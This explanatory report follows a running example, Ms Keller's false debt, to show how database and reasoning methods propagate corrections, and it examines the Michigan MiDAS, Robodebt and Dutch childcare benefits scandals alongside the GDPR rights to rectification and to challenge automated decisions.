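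Minimal change and truth maintenance can give different results, although Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, treat the first as the principle that accompanies the second. AGM's belief set does not record why the reasoner holds each belief. The office could give up "Ms Keller has a debt" and keep "we should hold her payment", since the second statement does not by itself imply the first. This preserves more of the old beliefs, but it is the failure that leaves people without their money after a correction. Doyle's system would withdraw the hold because the debt was its only justification.

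AGM also requires that giving up a belief and then adding it back restores everything the reasoner believed before. Suppose the office believes that Ms Keller owes money to the furniture shop, and therefore that she has a debt. It gives up both beliefs, then later learns that she does have a debt, to a telephone company. By this rule it must again believe that she owes the furniture shop. A record of justifications avoids this mistake, because the telephone bill is no reason to believe anything about furniture.

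### Stored query results

A similar problem arises in databases. A *view* is a table computed from other tables, and many databases store the result to avoid recomputing it each time someone needs it. When a row in an underlying table changes, the stored view may be wrong. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) gave algorithms that compute only the changes to the view, which often takes less computation than rebuilding it.

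Their *counting* method stores, next to each row of the view, the number of ways the database can derive it. Suppose a view lists everyone with at least one unpaid debt. Ms Keller has one debt on file and Mr Brandt has two, so her row has a count of 1 and his has a count of 2. If the register withdraws one debt for each of them, her count falls to 0 and her row disappears, while his falls to 1 and his row stays. Mr Brandt's remaining debt plays the same role as the missing tenancy agreement in Doyle's system. The database can keep these counts with little or no extra work, since it has to go through the derivations anyway.

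Views can also be recursive, meaning that some of their rows follow from other rows of the same view. Suppose that a view lists everyone who receives the register's data, directly or through someone else. The credit bureau buys data from the register and passes it to a lender, and the lender reports it back to the bureau. A landlord gets the data from both the bureau and the benefits office. Now the bureau ends its contract with the register:

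| Recipient | Sources before the change | Sources counted afterwards | Delete step | Rederive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | Register | 1 | Stays | Stays |
| Credit bureau | Register, lender | 1 | Deleted | Stays deleted |
| Lender | Bureau | 1 | Deleted | Stays deleted |
| Landlord | Benefits office, bureau | 2 | Deleted | Restored through the benefits office |

Simply counting sources gives the wrong answer here, because the bureau and the lender still have each other as sources. Both therefore stay in the view, although nothing new reaches either of them. Counting whole chains of derivation doesn't help, because a chain can go round the loop any number of times.

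For recursive views, Gupta and colleagues therefore offer a second method, *delete and rederive*. According to *Maintaining views incrementally* (2015), a reader's notes on their paper, the method first deletes more rows than necessary and then derives some of them again. In the example, it deletes every recipient that had any route through the cancelled contract. It then checks whether the remaining rows still support any of the deleted ones, and restores the landlord, which has a route through the benefits office. The bureau and the lender have routes only through each other, so they stay deleted.

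A database can safely delete too much and then restore some of it, because nobody outside needs to see the intermediate state. But an office that stopped everyone's payments and then restarted the justified ones would cause a great deal of harm in the meantime.

### A vocabulary for provenance

Counting records how many derivations a row has, but not where they came from. Database researchers have since distinguished several kinds of provenance, and Marchioro and colleagues list where-, why- and how-provenance. Where-provenance identifies where a value was copied from, and why-provenance identifies the rows that were enough to produce a result. How-provenance also records how those rows combined.

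How-provenance can take the form of a small piece of algebra, in which multiplication joins things that a result needs together and addition joins alternatives. Let *r* stand for the register entry, *m* for the belief that the entry matches Ms Keller, and *t* for the missing tenancy agreement. The request for documents then has the provenance

*r* × *m* + *t*.

Replacing every letter with 1 gives 2, the number of derivations that the counting method would store. The terms give the sets {*r*, *m*} and {*t*}, which together form a label of the kind de Kleer used. Setting *m* to 0 leaves *t*, so the request still stands. It also reduces *r* × *m*, the provenance of the hold on her payment, to 0, so no derivation of the hold remains.

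All of this assumes one database. Different systems need a common format if they are to exchange such records, and W3C's PROV, which dates from 2013, serves this purpose. Its *activities* use and produce *entities*, such as pieces of data, and its *agents* are the people, organisations or programs responsible. In a simplified form of its notation, part of Ms Keller's case looks like this:

```
used(summarising, database_row)
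wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarising)
wasDerivedFrom(summary, database_row)
wasAssociatedWith(summarising, benefits_office)
wasInvalidatedBy(register_entry, correction)
```

The last line records that a correction invalidated the register entry, but it does not invalidate the summary too. PROV is a vocabulary for describing what happened, so someone still has to write a program that follows the derivations and decides what to do at each one.

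### Undoing actions

A program can relabel a belief, but that doesn't restore the payment the benefits office stopped or take back the letter it may have sent to a landlord. Databases handle ordinary mistakes of this kind with *transactions*, groups of changes that either all take effect or none do. If a transaction fails halfway, the database restores the old values. This works badly for long jobs, because a transaction that takes hours or days ties up the data it uses and delays everyone else.

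Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of shorter transactions, which they called a *saga*. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, and other transactions can run in between. If the job cannot be completed, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the part that it has already done. Suppose that the office's procedure for a suspicious claim has three steps:

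| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Hold the payment | Release it with arrears |
| Write to the landlord that the rent will be late | Write again to withdraw the first letter |
| Open a fraud case | Close the case |

The third step fails because the fraud department finds that Ms Keller's date of birth doesn't match the debtor's. The saga then works backwards through its completed steps, so the office writes to the landlord again and then releases the payment. The landlord has now received two letters and may still have doubts about his tenant.

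Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, worked out what compensation can achieve. They were also interested in transactions that finished normally but that someone later found to be mistaken for reasons outside the database. Ms Keller's payment hold is an example, because the software correctly processed a false entry. Standard databases of the time offered no way to undo such a transaction.

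Once other transactions have read the new values, a database that restores the old ones must also undo those transactions, then any that read their results, and so on. Korth and colleagues call this *cascading aborts*. A compensating transaction instead leaves the later transactions in place and changes the current state to account for the mistake. The resulting state may differ from what it would have been without the mistake.

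An invented bank account shows the difference. Ms Keller has €400, and the bank wrongly deducts €200. Her balance is now below €250, so the bank charges a €15 fee. Then a friend pays her €50, which leaves €235.

| Method | Final balance | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the balance from before the error | €400 | The friend's €50 disappears |
| Refund the wrong deduction | €435 | She has still paid the fee |
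| Rerun the later steps without the error | €450 | Nothing, inside the database |

Korth and colleagues compare the outcome with the rerun, meaning what the later transactions would have done if the mistaken one had never taken place. The friend's €50 payment causes no difficulty because it and the €200 refund *commute*, their term for operations that give the same result in either order. But the fee depends on the balance when the bank checks it, so a later refund doesn't remove the fee. A careful compensating action would return the fee too, but only if its designer knew that the error had caused it.

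Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns something to a shop. The sale may already have led the shop to order a replacement from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to give a refund or store credit, whether to cancel the order, and whether to keep the address. These decisions depend on the shop's policy, so they can't be determined from the original sale alone. Sometimes a system can work out the compensating action from the original program and the log, but otherwise a programmer has to define it beforehand. Once someone has decided to compensate, the compensating transaction has to finish, since Korth and colleagues see no sense in aborting it.

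### When the records are out of reach

These methods give exact results only under demanding conditions. The system must have a record of every dependency, one owner must be able to change every record, and the system must be able to recompute each conclusion exactly as it would have been without the false premise.

Even inside one program, the record of dependencies is only as complete as its builders make it. De Kleer's system treats statements as symbols without content, so it records a dependency only if the reasoning program supplies it. Two forms of the same statement must also share one node, or the method loses many of its advantages. If the office stores "A. Keller owes €1,900" and "Ms Keller has a court debt" as unrelated statements, withdrawing one does not withdraw the other. Wang and colleagues, who apply truth maintenance to the memories of AI agents, supply the dependencies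 in their test cases in advance and leave finding them in ordinary text to later work.

When data leaves an organisation, common ownership is the first condition to fail. The register can record that it sold the debt to the credit bureau, but it cannot relabel a row in the bureau's database. The bureau could recompute its own files if it learned of the correction and chose to act. The record of dependencies also often breaks when data moves between organisations. Marchioro and colleagues observe that many provenance systems, including those built on PROV, cover a single experiment or workflow and omit the links between organisations. They propose giving each dataset a permanent identifier, so that when one laboratory's output becomes another's input, it has the same name in both records. This would help a correction reach the receiving laboratory, which would still have to rerun its analysis.

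A person who reads a false record creates dependencies that nobody can write down. A log may show that a caseworker opened Ms Keller's summary, but not that the summary made the reader suspicious of Ms Keller's next letter, or that the caseworker mentioned the debt to a colleague. The office can't erase the summary from the caseworker's memory and rerun her judgement without it. The best remedy available is probably to give a clean file to another caseworker, but this produces a new judgement by someone else.

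Training a model on the record breaks the chain of dependencies in a different place. A single company may own the training data, the program and the finished weights, and may have logged every page it used, but it can tell from the log only that the model as a whole depends on all of those pages. Exact recomputation would mean repeating all of pre-training without the false page. Training also involves random choices, so unless the company reproduced all of them, the new model would differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to Ms Keller. Incremental methods save work by recomputing only what depends on the change, but in a trained model almost every weight may depend on it.

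## Automated benefit and debt decisions, from 2013

Ms Keller's false debt began with a clerk's mistake about one person. When an agency applies a faulty rule to its whole caseload, it makes the same mistake about everyone the rule fits badly. If its program also sends the bills, people can get one before anyone has looked at their files. This happened in Michigan from 2013 and in Australia from 2015. Officials played a larger part in the decisions in the Netherlands, where the government has since recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims.

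### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to detect benefit fraud. The state wanted to make the agency more efficient, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). By August 2015 the agency had used MiDAS to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud, most of them wrongly.

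Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that the agency had automatically added large fines. Some of the conclusions also rested on missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a fault in importing data into MiDAS. The agency therefore often accused people without all the information it needed, and missing data could lead to a finding of fraud when it should have prompted someone to ask questions.

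A fraud finding stood unless the accused person appealed before a deadline. People who appealed usually won. The state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8 percent of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But in April the auditor found that the agency had failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

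The appeals imply an error rate of 92 percent. That figure alone would be a poor guide to all 40,000 cases, because people with a good defense are more likely to appeal, but later reports give a similar rate, up to 93 percent, for the whole period without human supervision. Both figures are rates of false *fraud* findings. Some of the people may have been overpaid through an honest mistake, which would justify recovering the money but not fining them.

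By the time many people could contest the accusation, the agency had already taken money from their wages and tax refunds. After a federal lawsuit, it agreed to review its fraud cases and reverse them where warranted, but one claimant, Jason Doss, told Bridge Michigan that he was still hoping to get his money back. Other claimants sued the state for damages in 2015. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the state resisted until its Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they were entitled to compensation. The state settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

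The settlement covers only people from whom the agency first took money on or after March 9, 2015. Anyone whose money it first took earlier gets nothing from the settlement, even if the accusation was false. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the lawyers' list has about 8,100 names, or one in five of those accused. The people on it receive an average of about $2,500 before legal fees. Michigan had paid about $50 million for the system, which was supposed to raise revenue.

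### How averaging creates a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, paid benefits fortnightly and reduced them as the earnings people reported for each fortnight rose. From 2015 to 2019, the department ran a program, known in Australia as Robodebt, that spread the tax office's figure for a person's annual earnings evenly across the fortnights and raised a debt if the result suggested they had been overpaid. The government promoted it as a way to recover A$1.7 billion, and it affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

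Suppose that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefit for the next 13. She reports everything correctly. To keep the sums simple, take an invented benefit that pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. With earnings *e*, the benefit due is

*B*(*e*) = max(0, 600 − 0.5 × max(0, *e* − 200)).

Her income for the year is A$26,000, and dividing it by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight.

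| For the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit due in total | A$7,800 | A$2,600 |
| Benefit paid | A$7,800 | A$7,800 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,200 |

The tax office's figure is correct in both columns. The error is to infer that someone who earned A$26,000 in a year earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

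A fairer program might also credit her with A$200 for each fortnight she worked and claimed nothing, but it would still find a debt of A$2,600. In this example the benefit runs out at earnings of A$1,400 a fortnight, so the last A$600 of her fortnightly wages had no effect on what she was due. Averaging moves that money into fortnights where every extra dollar reduces her benefit. Other earnings patterns cause averaging to overstate the benefit due. Someone on benefit all year who alternates between earning A$400 and nothing is due A$14,300, while averaging gives A$15,600 and could hide a real overpayment. Averaging is reliable for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings vary.

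People who received a notice had to show that the average was wrong, usually with payslips. The payslips could be very old, because in 2016 Parliament had removed a six-year limit on recovering such debts. Some people could not respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department was supposed to exclude or assist vulnerable people, whose files it flagged, but the flags often lapsed. It also passed some debts to private collectors.

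Legal advice in 2014, before the scheme started, warned that averaging would be unlawful. In early 2015 the Department of Social Services, which makes benefits policy, raised the need for a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt found the proposal misleading, according to LSJ, a lawyers' magazine.

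### Why the tribunal's rulings did not spread

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions at two levels. On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, who worked there for almost 40 years, issued the first of five decisions explaining why Robodebts were unlawful. According to The New Daily (2023), he found that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt, and that an average was too weak as evidence. In his view, the department had to prove that the money was owed.

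The Royal Commission counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected income averaging, according to a minister criticising the previous government in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. That is about one ruling for every thousand people in the scheme. A successful appeal removed that person's debt, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

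After each loss, the department neither appealed to the tribunal's second level nor changed its method. The Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on benefits, so other recipients and their lawyers could not look up Carney's reasons and rely on them. An appeal would have made the cases public. The Commission concluded that by not appealing, the government avoided publicity about what the decisions said and how many there were.

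Carney told the Commission that the department normally "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake, which makes its failure to do so here look deliberate. But the manager of the appeals branch, Ms Bundy, admitted that she had not read a key ruling, and said that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to another report in The New Daily (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year. Poor internal reporting may explain why one manager missed one ruling, but it is a weak explanation for missing 424 rulings.

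A truth maintenance system would have withdrawn every debt that depended on averaging once someone rejected the method. The department was well placed to do the same, since it held all the debts and had the power to cancel them. Its later refunds suggest that it could also find those based on averaging. But it had no rule requiring it to reconsider the other debts when it lost an argument about one. The scheme ended in 2019 after a case reached the Federal Court.

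The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that both departments alert their senior officials to significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on benefits. It also recommends that agencies give people a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, publish the rules behind those decisions, and generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. These measures would make it harder for officials to overlook a ruling, but none requires an agency to stop using a method as soon as the tribunal rejects it.

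### Australia's refunds and two settlements

The government made most of its refunds in late 2020. In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement that added about A$112 million, which people received in September 2022. According to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, these payments resembled the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid. The payments averaged about A$280 across some 400,000 people.

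The Royal Commission then found that officials had gone ahead with the scheme although they knew it was unlawful. Gordon Legal, the claimants' law firm, appealed the first settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The court approved this on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered (The New Daily, 2026), so the average payment would be about A$3,800. Many others may not have qualified, or may have missed the notice Services Australia sent in November 2025. Gordon Legal expected to start paying before the end of 2026, about seven years after the scheme stopped.

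News reports put the total redress at A$2.4 billion, but that includes A$1.76 billion in debts that the government refunded or cancelled. The government had collected about A$750 million of those debts, and cancelling the rest only spared people from paying money they had never owed. The two settlements provided A$587 million in new compensation on top of the refunds.

Robodebt also failed on the government's own terms. The government had to repay what it had collected, and the two settlements cost it about A$660 million more, including up to A$73.5 million for legal costs and administration. These amounts exclude the cost of running the scheme and the inquiry.

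### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and can reclaim it if they turn out not to qualify. To catch fraud, the tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which claims officials should examine. Officials then stopped benefits and demanded money back, sometimes for whole years. Parents could object and go to court, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court largely upheld the authority's strict approach, so an appeal often left the decision unchanged.

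The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge of redress for victims, lists five signs of prejudice that the government now uses to recognise them: officials stopped a parent's benefit without assessing the individual case, demanded too many documents, ran a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for missing information, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Parents had to prove their entitlement with complete paperwork, and officials could treat a missing document as proof that they were not entitled.

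By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Applicants first get a quick check and then a full assessment, in which a caseworker goes through each year and listens to the parent's account. About 14,740 of the recognised parents, a third of the total, failed the quick check and qualified only after the full assessment. If the scheme had stopped at the quick check, it would have wronged many of these parents again.

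Recognised parents get back the money that the authority wrongly collected. They also receive 25 percent of the amount at issue for material damage, and €500 for each half-year between the first bad news and the final assessment. For €20,000 and a wait of 12 years, the two extra sums are

0.25 × €20,000 + 24 × €500 = €17,000.

Every recognised parent receives at least €30,000 in compensation. About 61 percent got no more than that from the assessment, so the minimum determined the amount for most parents, rather than the formula. The average was about €40,400.

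Parents can also object to these decisions. By the end of 2025, the repair organisation had received 19,903 objections and closed 11,200. Nearly half of those closed ended without a ruling, often because the two sides settled. Where the organisation did rule, it upheld 21 percent in full and 16 percent in part. In February 2026, about 7,400 parents still had an objection pending against their full assessment, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026).

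The scheme may also have paid people who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Part of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit the authority stopped because they had supposedly never answered its letters. If the authority could not show that it had sent the letters, an assessor could count this in the parent's favour. The authority does have records of sent mail, and critics want the government to use them to recheck the cases.

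Palmen rejects NRC's account. She argues that the mail records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. She also refuses to repeat the assessments, because the government promised parents that they could keep the money and a recheck would delay everyone else. Her first argument is a fair objection to using the records alone, but it does not show that NRC's number is wrong. That number is hard to check because the repair organisation never recorded a missing reply as a separate ground for recognition, so it cannot find the decisions that depended on that ground.

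The repair had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to questions from the lower house of parliament.

### Damage that a refund leaves behind

A refund returns the money, but the person may already have lost a home or a job trying to pay the debt. Felicity Button, one of the lead Robodebt claimants, told reporters that people had gone through divorce and bankruptcy. The Royal Commission found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

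Some of this damage also leaves true records behind. Suppose an agency seizes a worker's wages over a false debt and she falls behind on her rent. Her landlord evicts her, and her credit file lists the arrears. She cannot have the entry corrected as inaccurate, because she did miss the payments. To repair her file, someone would have to accept that the false debt caused the arrears and agree to disregard them.

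The Dutch government tries to pay for such losses separately. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had claimed for further damage, such as a lost house, job or business, and the ministry expected about 26,000 claims in total. Only about 3,300 parents had received this compensation by March, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Another 9,000 were waiting for a commission that calculates each person's actual loss. The commission would have needed ten to twenty years at its existing pace, so the government asked these parents to choose one of two quicker routes that pay standard amounts.

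The standard amounts save time because parents do not have to prove every euro of their loss. A parent who wants an individual calculation instead must show how large the loss was and that the benefits affair probably caused it, and the result can be lower than the standard offer. Even on the quicker routes, parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years have to substantiate their damage, according to a March 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer. These rules protect public money but put some of the burden of proof back on people whom the state had already asked for too much paperwork.

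In a parliamentary committee debate that month, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, a member raised the cases of children whom the authorities had taken into care. Compensation may help such a family, but it cannot make up for the time they spent apart.

A compensation payment can cause new problems if another office treats it as income or savings. The Dutch tax authority disregards the compensation when it taxes people's assets, but the government cannot arrange this for the roughly 1,700 parents it supports in 45 other countries, some of whom may lose local benefits as a result. Foreign creditors also do not have to observe the Dutch one-year pause on debt collection. Australia is changing its laws so that the new Robodebt payments do not count as income for people on benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements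 and income*. An exemption from income tax is to follow.

Dutch parents can claim penalty payments when the government misses a legal deadline for deciding their case. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen conceded that the system could not handle so many parents on time and had therefore not complied with the law.

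Palmen wants every parent to have financial compensation by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that four in five parents choose a foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, where they can tell their story, although the government's online route is faster. In September 2026 the foundation was closing about 300 claims a month and needed to close at least 675. It had about 7,250 claims in July, which would take two years to close at September's rate even if nobody else applied. About 1,000 parents had signed up but got no further. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that in mid-October the government expected to miss its target, and that Palmen told parliament another year would cost about €200 million.

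## Rights to rectification, notice and challenge, from 2018

While the Dutch tax authority was pursuing parents over childcare benefits, it also kept a list of people it suspected of fraud. In April 2022 the Dutch data protection regulator fined it €3.7 million over this list, including €750,000 for entries that were wrong or out of date. The regulator was enforcing the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, an EU law that has applied since May 25, 2018. The GDPR gives people rights against any *controller*, its term for an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Several of its articles can be used together to correct a false entry and then the decisions that relied on it.

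### From the register to its recipients

The court register still lists a stranger's furniture debt under Ms Keller's name, and the benefits office is still withholding her payment. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires every controller to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This duty applies even if nobody complains. It also covers copies, so the benefits office and the credit bureau are each responsible for their own.

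If the register doesn't notice its mistake, Ms Keller can demand rectification under Article 16. The register normally has a month to respond, or three if the request is complex, and it usually cannot charge her. She may have to supply evidence, but in *Deldits* (2025) the EU's Court of Justice limited what a controller can demand. Hungary's asylum register had listed a transgender refugee as a woman, and officials would not change the entry without proof of surgery. The Court held that they could ask for evidence reasonably needed to show that the entry was wrong, but could not require proof of surgery.

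While the register checks her claim, Article 18 lets her have the entry *restricted*. The register may then store it, but may use it only with her consent or for a few purposes such as legal claims and important public interests. The American Act has no similar pause for an ordinary dispute. A pause could prevent many wrong decisions. If an office makes 10 decisions a day using the entry, a restriction that took effect everywhere after two days would limit the decisions based on the error to 20, compared with 300 after a month's delay. But a court register might argue that showing its entries to creditors serves an important public interest.

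Article 19 requires the register to report a correction, erasure or restriction to every recipient of the data, unless this "proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". It has no cut-off like the six months in American law. Ms Keller can also ask who the recipients are. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court held that people who ask where their data went are generally entitled to the recipients' names, not just a category such as "advertisers". After leaving the EU, the UK kept the duty to notify recipients in *Rights of the data subject*, a chapter of its own version of the GDPR.

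The notice may still not reach everything that needs correcting. The AI summary and the risk score never left the benefits office, so there is no recipient to notify. The office has to work out for itself that the corrected database row means both are wrong. A lender that bought Ms Keller's file from the credit bureau may not be notified either, because Article 19 covers corrections made in accordance with Article 16, which begins with a request from the person. If the bureau corrects its copy only because the register told it to, it could argue that it has no duty to tell the lender. Ms Keller would be safer sending the bureau her own request.

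The Court has been stricter about copies of entries that expire. Germany's public insolvency register deleted the record of a person's discharge from debt after six months, but the credit bureau SCHUFA kept its copy for three years. In December 2023 the Court ruled that a credit bureau cannot keep such a record for longer than the public register does. A bureau must therefore delete its copy by the time the register deletes the original, even if it receives no notice.

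### The border watchlist that officers could not correct

On October 2, 2024, the UK Home Office replaced its border information platform with Helios. According to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*, Helios lets officers search watchlists that remain in separately maintained systems. This *federated* design should make corrections easier to spread, because officers search the watchlist owner's record and a change there should appear in the next search. But someone has to tell the owner that the record is wrong, and the officers most likely to notice had no good way to do so.

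Before Helios, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Officers using Helios could not amend a record themselves and had to report the mistake to whoever owned the source data. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, published in November 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, states that the Home Office had set up no dedicated channel for these reports. The department had also told staff to leave personal information out of them, which made it "virtually impossible" to identify the record that needed correcting. The instruction was probably meant to protect privacy, but it left false information about people in place.

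Between October 2 and 11, staff sent 87 rectification requests to the old correction team, which could no longer change the relevant records. The Home Office later acknowledged that other staff may not have reported errors because they didn't know how. It introduced a temporary online form on October 25, 2025, more than a year after the launch. Officers could identify cases by reference number, and someone would investigate each report and correct or delete the data where necessary.

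By March 2026 officers had raised more than 6,500 incidents through the form, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Those figures suggest that most reports were justified, although one report may concern several records. They also suggest that many errors went unreported before the form existed. At the rate of the first ten days, officers would have sent about 3,400 requests in the 388 days before the form existed, but they sent nearly twice as many in roughly five months with a working form.

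The number of travellers harmed is unknown. According to the regulator's summary, inaccurate information led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks, but the fuller account mentions only the potential for this. Infosecurity Magazine reported that nobody had complained to the Home Office, perhaps because the Home Office had never told the people it stopped that a false record was the reason. The rights to rectification and restriction are of little use to people who don't know there is an entry to dispute.

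The Information Commissioner's Office found that the Home Office had breached the duty of accuracy and the duty to build data protection into a system from the start. It took the Home Office's later repairs into account and issued a reprimand, a formal finding that carries no fine. It also told the Home Office that its permanent solution must be able to identify and correct inaccurate information without delay.

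### When a program makes the decision

Correcting the register would not restart Ms Keller's payment. To restart it, she might turn to Article 22, which covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, a controller may make such a decision only if the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorises it.

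In the first two cases, the person can at least explain her side, contest the decision, and have a human step in. In the third, the GDPR leaves suitable safeguards to the law that authorises the decision. A benefits office would probably rely on such a law, so Ms Keller may have weaker rights against the state than against a bank.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or gives people a right they have to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, point out that the answer has far-reaching consequences for individuals and organisations. If people had to invoke the right, a program could unlawfully refuse thousands and only those who objected would have a case. The Court of Justice settled the question in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, where it treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle.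 Thomas Helbing, a lawyer, reads it the same way in his guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*.

The SCHUFA case began when a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so she could have been left without an explanation from anyone.

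The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court handling the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low. The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal. National courts still have to decide how strongly a particular lender relies on a score, which may require evidence that an applicant cannot easily get.

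*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit-checking firm had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the firm could show how different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

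An explanation of this kind can still miss the error. Ms Keller's false debt counts twice in her score, so her payment would still be on hold if only the debt field in the database were removed. If the office tells her only that, she might conclude that the debt made no difference and stop contesting it. The explanation helps only if the office works out the result without everything that came from the debt, and to do that it needs to know what each input came from.

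### Whether a score can be inaccurate

Ms Keller can prove that the debt isn't hers, but it is harder to say what would make a score of 0.62 inaccurate. The leading case concerns Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an exam and wanted to see his script. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. That did not entitle him to correct his wrong answers, because the purpose of the script was to show what he knew on the day. The script would be inaccurate if someone had mixed it up with another candidate's or lost some of its pages, or if the comments did not record what the examiner thought.

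European data protection regulators took a similar approach to predictions in their joint guidelines of 2018. They accept that people can seek rectification of a profile or score as well as the data behind it. In their example, a medical computer system places a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate if she never develops it, since the system only assigned her to a higher-risk group. She may still be able to add a statement with further information.

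On this approach, Ms Keller has a good case against any score that used the false debt. She could also correct a summary that lists her as having attended debt advice when she had only interpreted for a neighbour. Her position would be much less certain if a model had all the right facts but estimated her risk badly. Correcting what a chatbot says about someone is also difficult, because the model has no single field to change.

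In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law gives people much less control over conclusions about them than over the data they supply, and they propose the right named in the title as a remedy. One of their main examples is a 2014 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that an immigration office's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself the applicant's personal data.

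Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which can invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation and are hard to verify even though important decisions depend on them. The controller would have to justify such inferences in advance. The benefits office, for example, would have to explain why a person's debts are an acceptable basis for suspecting fraud and why this suspicion is relevant to holding payments. It would also have to show that its data and methods are reliable. Ms Keller could later challenge an unreasonable inference.

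One objection is that the law may not need a new right. In Nowak's case, the court treated an examiner's opinion as personal data, and Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argue in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!* (2020) that the existing accuracy principle should apply to opinions. A new right would also conflict with trade secrets and freedom of expression, as Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge. Regulators or courts would have to decide which inferences are acceptable, and reasonable people disagree about that.

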